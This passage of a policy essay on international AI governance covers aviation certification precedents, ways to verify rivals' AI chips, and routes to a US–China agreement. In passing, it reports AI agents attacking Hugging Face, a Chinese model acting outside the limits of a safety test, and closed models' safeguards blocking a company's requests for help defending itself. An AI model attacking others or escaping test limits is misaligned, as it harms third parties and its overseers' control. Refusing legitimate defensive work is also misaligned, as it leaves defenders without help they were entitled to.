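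Chinese airlines can fly the C919 abroad on Chinese certificates under the Chicago Convention's recognition rule, and Air China began a daily service to Mongolia in August 2026. But the rule doesn't oblige other countries to let their own airlines register the aircraft, so European airlines still need EASA's approval, and many authorities elsewhere look to EASA or the FAA for guidance. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) quotes an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company as saying that Western certification would increase the jet's opportunities.

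COMAC first sought EASA's approval in 2019. The pandemic interrupted the work, and COMAC restarted its application in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024). It hoped to finish in 2025, but in April of that year EASA's director said approval would take another three to six years (Business Recorder, 2025).

Governments have used the aircraft trade as leverage. During a trade dispute in 2025, the United States suspended exports of engines for China's C919 airliner, then later restored them. A joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran makes the engines. China is now testing its own engine, the CJ-1000A, which it may certify in 2027 or 2028. Fitting it to the C919 would count as a major design change, so regulators would have to re-examine matters such as structural loads and airflow over the wings.

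Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in early 2026 China appeared to be holding up deliveries of new Airbus jets to influence EASA's decision on the C919. About 20 aircraft were affected, according to Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026). Airbus called the problem an "administrative topic" and said in April that it was over. The halt was the main reason Airbus's inventory grew by about $5.8 billion in the quarter, according to The Standard's *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets*. EASA said its work was progressing with China's full cooperation.

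In late November 2026, EASA had still not approved the C919, and no foreign airline was flying it (Wu, 2026, *Beyond Western Validation*). Two unnamed sources said in July that EASA's pilots were finishing their test flights, part of the third of four approval steps, but that approval was not imminent (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). China has also sought acceptance one country at a time, so far mainly for the C909, a smaller COMAC jet. Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of trial flights before it let an airline operate the C909. On 9 November, Thailand signed a memorandum on accepting aviation products that China has approved.

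EASA may be reviewing COMAC's application slowly out of caution. The three years since COMAC restarted it are well within the five that EASA allows for large aircraft. But outsiders can't easily tell caution from protectionism, because most of the test data are confidential and Europe has Airbus to protect. An American review of a Chinese AI model would arouse at least as much suspicion, particularly if the same government also decided whether China could buy chips. It would be sensible for separate bodies to make those two decisions.

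The C919 case also gives some grounds for optimism. European pilots went to Shanghai and deliberately stalled and spun an aircraft that China's government regards as a national project. COMAC allowed this because it wants to sell aircraft abroad. A Chinese AI laboratory might allow similar access if approval were worth as much to it.

### What rivals could check without learning secrets

Several ways to check on another country's AI development already exist, but most show where the chips are, not how they are being used.

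| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Who owns most advanced chips | Researchers do this from public sources |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | In use, though power records need the host country's help |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are at a site | Established for export controls, no US–China agreement for AI |
| Signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Prototype, with Nvidia developing a version |
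| On-chip records | How much computing a chip has done | Basic counters exist, but secure ones are designs |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether declared work matches actual use | Mostly designs |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden projects and false declarations | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Jointly run tests | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Allied institutes do this, but a secure version for rivals is a design |

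Most of the world's frontier AI chips can be traced to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think better research could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located only 15% of the total.

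Satellites can find most large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automatic classifier detected every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, and missed all those that drew less. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach the EU's and California's thresholds, assuming that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

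| Chips at the hidden site | How easily others could find it | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Mostly visible to satellites unless the owner disguises it | 1 month | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 8 years | 79 years |

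A state would struggle to hide a training run at today's frontier. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take four years at a 10,000-chip site, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. But small sites become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell from 10^26 FLOP by two-thirds each year, after two years a 1,000-chip site could train a model with that ability in less than eleven months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. They don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which may be the harder problem.

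Electricity use is a rough guide to what a known site is doing, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator was not trying to disguise the activity.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Inspectors could count racks and check serial numbers without seeing any code, but they would need to watch for deception. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and put non-working copies with genuine-looking labels in their place. According to the indictment, one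 of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend checking that the equipment works. They also point out that nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared.

A cheaper method works out how far a chip could be from a trusted server by timing its reply. The server sends a message, and the chip answers using a key that only it holds. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected.

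These methods were designed to help the United States enforce its own export controls, and an agreement between equals would require more trust in the equipment. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would probably not accept evidence from American chips unless its own engineers could inspect the designs, and the United States would be equally wary of Chinese chips.

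On-chip records have the same problem and are further from being ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers built the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get them into wide use. If they started at the end of 2026, the secure versions would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Ansari argues that the records don't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use for their seals and cameras.

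Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three rely on hardware and three on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. If each layer missed half of all violations and the misses were independent, the three that rely on people would together miss one violation in eight, and all six would miss one in 64. In practice, a state could defeat several layers at once by keeping a secret project small and staffing it with loyal people.

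Counting chips doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, so rivals would also need to test models together. In one possible design, each country would bring sealed test questions to a small computer cluster that both had inspected, and only the scores would leave the building. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things nobody has built yet. As with domestic certification, the hardest part would be proving that the developer used the model it submitted.

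In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US Senate would not approve it, partly because the two countries disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August and September 1988, US scientists measured an explosion at a Soviet test site and Soviet scientists measured one at a US site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990.

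## Choosing a route to agreement

Joint measurements helped the United States and the Soviet Union because they already had a nuclear test treaty to attach them to. AI has no such treaty, and in 2026 governments and companies were pursuing four routes to one. The speeds in the table are rough guesses based on older agreements.

| Route | Who it would bind | How fast it could work | How it could fail | Position in early December 2026 |
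|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal body | Every state that joins | Years, unless the UN Security Council acts | The United States stays out, or the text is too vague to matter | UN talks are advisory, and China's new organisation has no major Western member |
| A club that grows | Its members | A year or two among allies | China builds a rival club | One company head's proposal and one British plan |
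| A US–China bargain | The two leading powers | Weeks for a pledge, much longer for rules that each can check | It collapses in a trade dispute, or stays too narrow | Talks have begun and produced two thin agreements |
| A US-led body with China inside | Its members, including both leading powers | Probably several years | China rejects the terms, or Congress does | Company proposals |

### What governments say they want

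The American position depends on who is speaking. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department) and claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it was. The same week, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was offering China the incident channel.

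In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A common minimum would, at least in principle, meet his condition about China because it would slow both countries, but it would have to be fairly robust to be worth having.

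China speaks more warmly about common rules. At the White House with Trump, Xi said that AI should always stay under human control. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and wants the United States to loosen its chip controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI-related technologies, partly because the technology might escape control or spread improperly. Beijing therefore accepts safety as a reason to withhold at least its own technology.

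European governments are more comfortable with written rules. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it contains no tests for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including the EU, France, China and India, backed a statement on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain has since become one of the keenest advocates of an international agreement.

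Developing countries disagree about what matters most. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister made human control the top priority but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wants independent tests against agreed thresholds before any new system is released. She and Rebecca Finlay made the case in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026).

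Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave Pakistan's worry some support. OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, and he told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help defending itself. The team used an open Chinese model instead. A baseline that required every model to block such requests could leave smaller companies and poorer countries less able to defend themselves, so it would need some way for legitimate defenders to get help.

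### A universal body

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in July 2026 in Geneva, where 170 countries took part and the panel presented its first assessment. The next session is due in May 2027.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind anyone. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the Geneva discussions on safe AI, want the UN to write a "common reference baseline" from existing documents, such as the G7's code of conduct and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. They also want small groups of countries to test products together under joint supervision, and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend. Their baseline would show each government what others already require and help it decide what to adopt. But a government could choose to adopt nothing, so it would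 not be a safety baseline like aviation's.

The Security Council has much more power. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. It could in theory impose a duty to test frontier models just as quickly. Altman and Amodei both addressed the Council on 23 September 2026 and asked governments to write shared rules, but the United States refused to support a new global structure. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could impose such a duty on every member only if the two had first agreed to it.

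China has started its own universal body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and launched a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. That may well attract members, but it gives the organisation little reason to start with strict safety rules. Such rules would apply mainly to Chinese developers, while their American competitors stayed outside.

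Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, proposes a more ambitious design for the organisation in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). States would first sign a general treaty, then add protocols as they reached agreement. The treaty would set minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would share a pool of computing power, and advanced members would pay into a fund for transferring technology to poorer ones.

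Huang argues that ICAO won near-universal adoption of its standards without sanctions because a state that deviates has to tell the others. The threat of losing foreign routes also played a part. If an AI body copied only the duty to notify, many states would probably report nothing. The shared computing pool is a better idea, since a state could lose access to it. But the United States would have to supply many of the chips, and it has spent years restricting their sale.

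*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2025, is closer to what Chinese institutions might accept. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several European universities. They would adopt unified standards, compliance audits and incident investigation from aviation and shipping. They would not copy existing institutions outright, because AI can act autonomously, keeps changing and spreads across every sector, which makes it hard to say where a regulator's job ends.

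The group's plan centres on the UN but relies on a few large states to begin. To help deal with slow international rule-making, the group proposes that major economies go first by recognising each other's test results in high-risk uses.

The Chicago Convention took effect in April 1947, 28 months after states signed it. But states had also signed an interim agreement at Chicago, which set up a provisional organisation with advisory powers. It opened in June 1945, six months after the conference, and could prepare standards while parliaments were still considering the convention. States could sign a similar interim agreement alongside an AI treaty.

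### A club that grows

Amodei's coalition of democracies would avoid most of the delay by starting with countries that already cooperate. Its offer of shared chips would appeal to a country that needs them and has no frontier developer to restrain, but much less to China, which the coalition would treat as an adversary from the start.

How much time such a club could devote to safety depends on its lead. Suppose its developers are six months ahead of China's. If each model has to pass a two-month review while work on the next one continues, the club's lead in released models shrinks to four months and stays there. But if members also slow their development by a fifth, China gains one month of progress every five months and catches up in less than two years. The club could therefore require careful testing without China, but it could not sustain a slowdown unless its lead was large or China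 slowed down too.

Amodei proposed a more inclusive approach at the Security Council, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. The two plans can coexist, with strict rules inside the coalition and a few bans for everyone. But China might be less willing to sign the bans if the same governments were organising to deny it chips.

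Britain is planning a broader but weaker agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 30 November statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

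The G20's advantage is that the United States, China, India and the EU are already members. Its disadvantages are that it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of accepting a rule, and each of the other 19 members has a 95% chance. If they all decide independently, the United States and China would both accept it 25% of the time, but the whole G20 would do so only 9% of the time (0.5² × 0.95^19). In practice, most of the others would probably follow if the United States and China agreed, so the gap would be smaller. Still, needing every member's consent gives the chair a reason to soften the text.

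Independent checks are the part of the Compact most worth defending. Trump and Xi have both endorsed human control in some form and agreed to exchange warnings about incidents, but neither has agreed to let an outsider examine a model before release. Britain's example may not help much, because Burnham would be asking other countries to accept checks that British law does not yet require. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

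### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The bilateral route has moved fastest. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led talks on AI in New York in September, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed.

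After the leaders' summit in Washington later in September, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, and would try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

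It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. The results the governments announced came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This sounds a little like a safety baseline, but nobody can comply with it until the minimum is defined.

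The other result was a pledge on military AI, which Bessent describes in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would leave out many smaller uses of force. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

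The pledge goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it applies to military systems, which a safety baseline would probably exempt, and the two leaders have made no promise about the commercial models a baseline would cover.

One advantage of putting trade officials in charge is that they can offer something in return for restraint, most obviously chips. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again, this time to cover those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that China had ordered few while it built its own. If China isn't buying the chips it can already get, the right to buy more of them is a weak inducement to accept inspections. Washington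 would have to offer something better than the H200, which the current administration seems very unlikely to do.

The AI dialogue might also stop if the two countries' trade talks broke down. Their trade truce expires in January 2027, though the leaders have agreed to maintain it, and they still disagree about rare earths as well as chips. Both results so far are promises between two leaders, which a later American president could drop without asking Congress.

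The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), written just before the September summit, advised low expectations because the United States and China have different priorities, politics and business models. Its author, Dylan Welch, still thought the talks worth holding because they could lay the groundwork for more serious coordination later. He also pointed out that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, had acted outside the intended limits of a safety test that year, much as American models had. Both governments therefore face this problem, and each would gain from learning how the other contains its models.

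A two-country agreement would bind far fewer states than a UN treaty, but it would cover the developers that matter most for preventing competition at the expense of safety. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

### An American-led body with China as a member

In May 2026, OpenAI raised the idea of a US-led body that China could join, and in July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum. Both were company proposals, and neither seemed likely to be adopted after Trump rejected global schemes in September.

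The idea is appealing because the leading country would supply the expertise while its main rival accepted the same rules. But China would have to trust an organisation run by its competitor. The United States tried something similar with communications satellites in 1964, when it founded Intelsat with its partners. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held more than half of the shares. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977, after new agreements had reduced American control.

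The International Atomic Energy Agency is a more encouraging precedent, although it took three and a half years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The Soviet Union objected at first, but then helped negotiate the agency's statute and was a founding member when it opened in July 1957. The difference seems to be that the Soviet Union had a part in writing the rules and a seat on the board.

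OpenAI's proposal would probably need the same change to succeed. Washington could call the first meeting and provide much of the money, but China would want a say in the tests and a share of the senior posts. The body would then hardly be US-led, and Congress might refuse to fund it. China also has an alternative in its own organisation, which already exists.

### Waiting for a crisis

All four routes depend on governments wanting an agreement more than they do now. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

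Nuclear safety partly supports this. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention requiring states to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They moved quickly partly because they could work from guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. But they did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, and it relies on states reviewing each other's reports.

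Covid-19 is a less encouraging example. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. The United States, which was by then leaving the organisation, took no part.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 were a much milder shock, since nobody died. About nine weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The two governments had other reasons to cooperate, so the incidents may not have caused the agreement. Still, as happened after Chernobyl, governments first promised to share warnings, and they have not yet agreed on how developers must work.

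The outcome of a crisis depends heavily on who gets the blame. If an American and a Chinese model failed in similar ways, both governments might accept common tests. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Congress would be more likely to demand an embargo. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor strategy for dangers that might not allow a second attempt. The useful lesson from 1986 is to have a text ready, so governments could agree on draft rules now, even if they expect to adopt them only after something goes wrong.

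### What could come first

A first agreement should be one that neither power would gain much by breaking. The table lists candidates roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Possible agreement | What a state could gain by breaking it | What its rival could check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | It avoids embarrassment | Whether warnings came before the news did | Agreed, with few details |
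| Shared methods for testing models | Very little | The methods themselves | On the agenda of the US–China dialogue |
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Little, unless it wants such weapons | Whether models refuse to help, but not secret state programmes | Amodei's proposal |
| Human control of major military action | Speed in wartime | Almost nothing | Agreed, with no explanation |
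| One required test before release | A few weeks' advantage | The release date and perhaps the test result | Proposed at the UN dialogue |
| A limit on capability or speed | Possibly a decisive lead | Little without access to data centres | Company proposals |

The easy items do little to reduce competition to cut safety work, because they don't take up a developer's time. A required test does, but it can be short at first. In the worked game, a hasty developer gains an extra 6 over a cautious rival. Suppose that gain comes from skipping two months of safety work and is proportional to the time skipped. Skipping a two-week test would then gain only about 1.4, and even a weak penalty, such as the embarrassment of being caught, might deter that. The proportionality is a guess, and a developer about to release days before its rival might gain much more than 1.4 from two weeks.

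Biological weapons are probably the best subject for the first test. Neither government wants terrorists to have them, and the test would leave both countries free to compete in almost everything else. A ban alone would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to make these weapons. The convention has no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to run a huge secret programme after signing it. A more useful agreement would have each government require its developers to show that a new model won't help a beginner build a weapon. The two countries could compare methods and scores without exchanging the most dangerous test questions.

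Such a rule might not need a new organisation, which is what the United States objected to in September. Since 2004 a Security Council resolution has required every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a test, the Council could, in a single vote, extend those duties to cover frontier AI developers. The requirement would be narrow and each state would enforce it at home, but it would apply to all 193 UN members.
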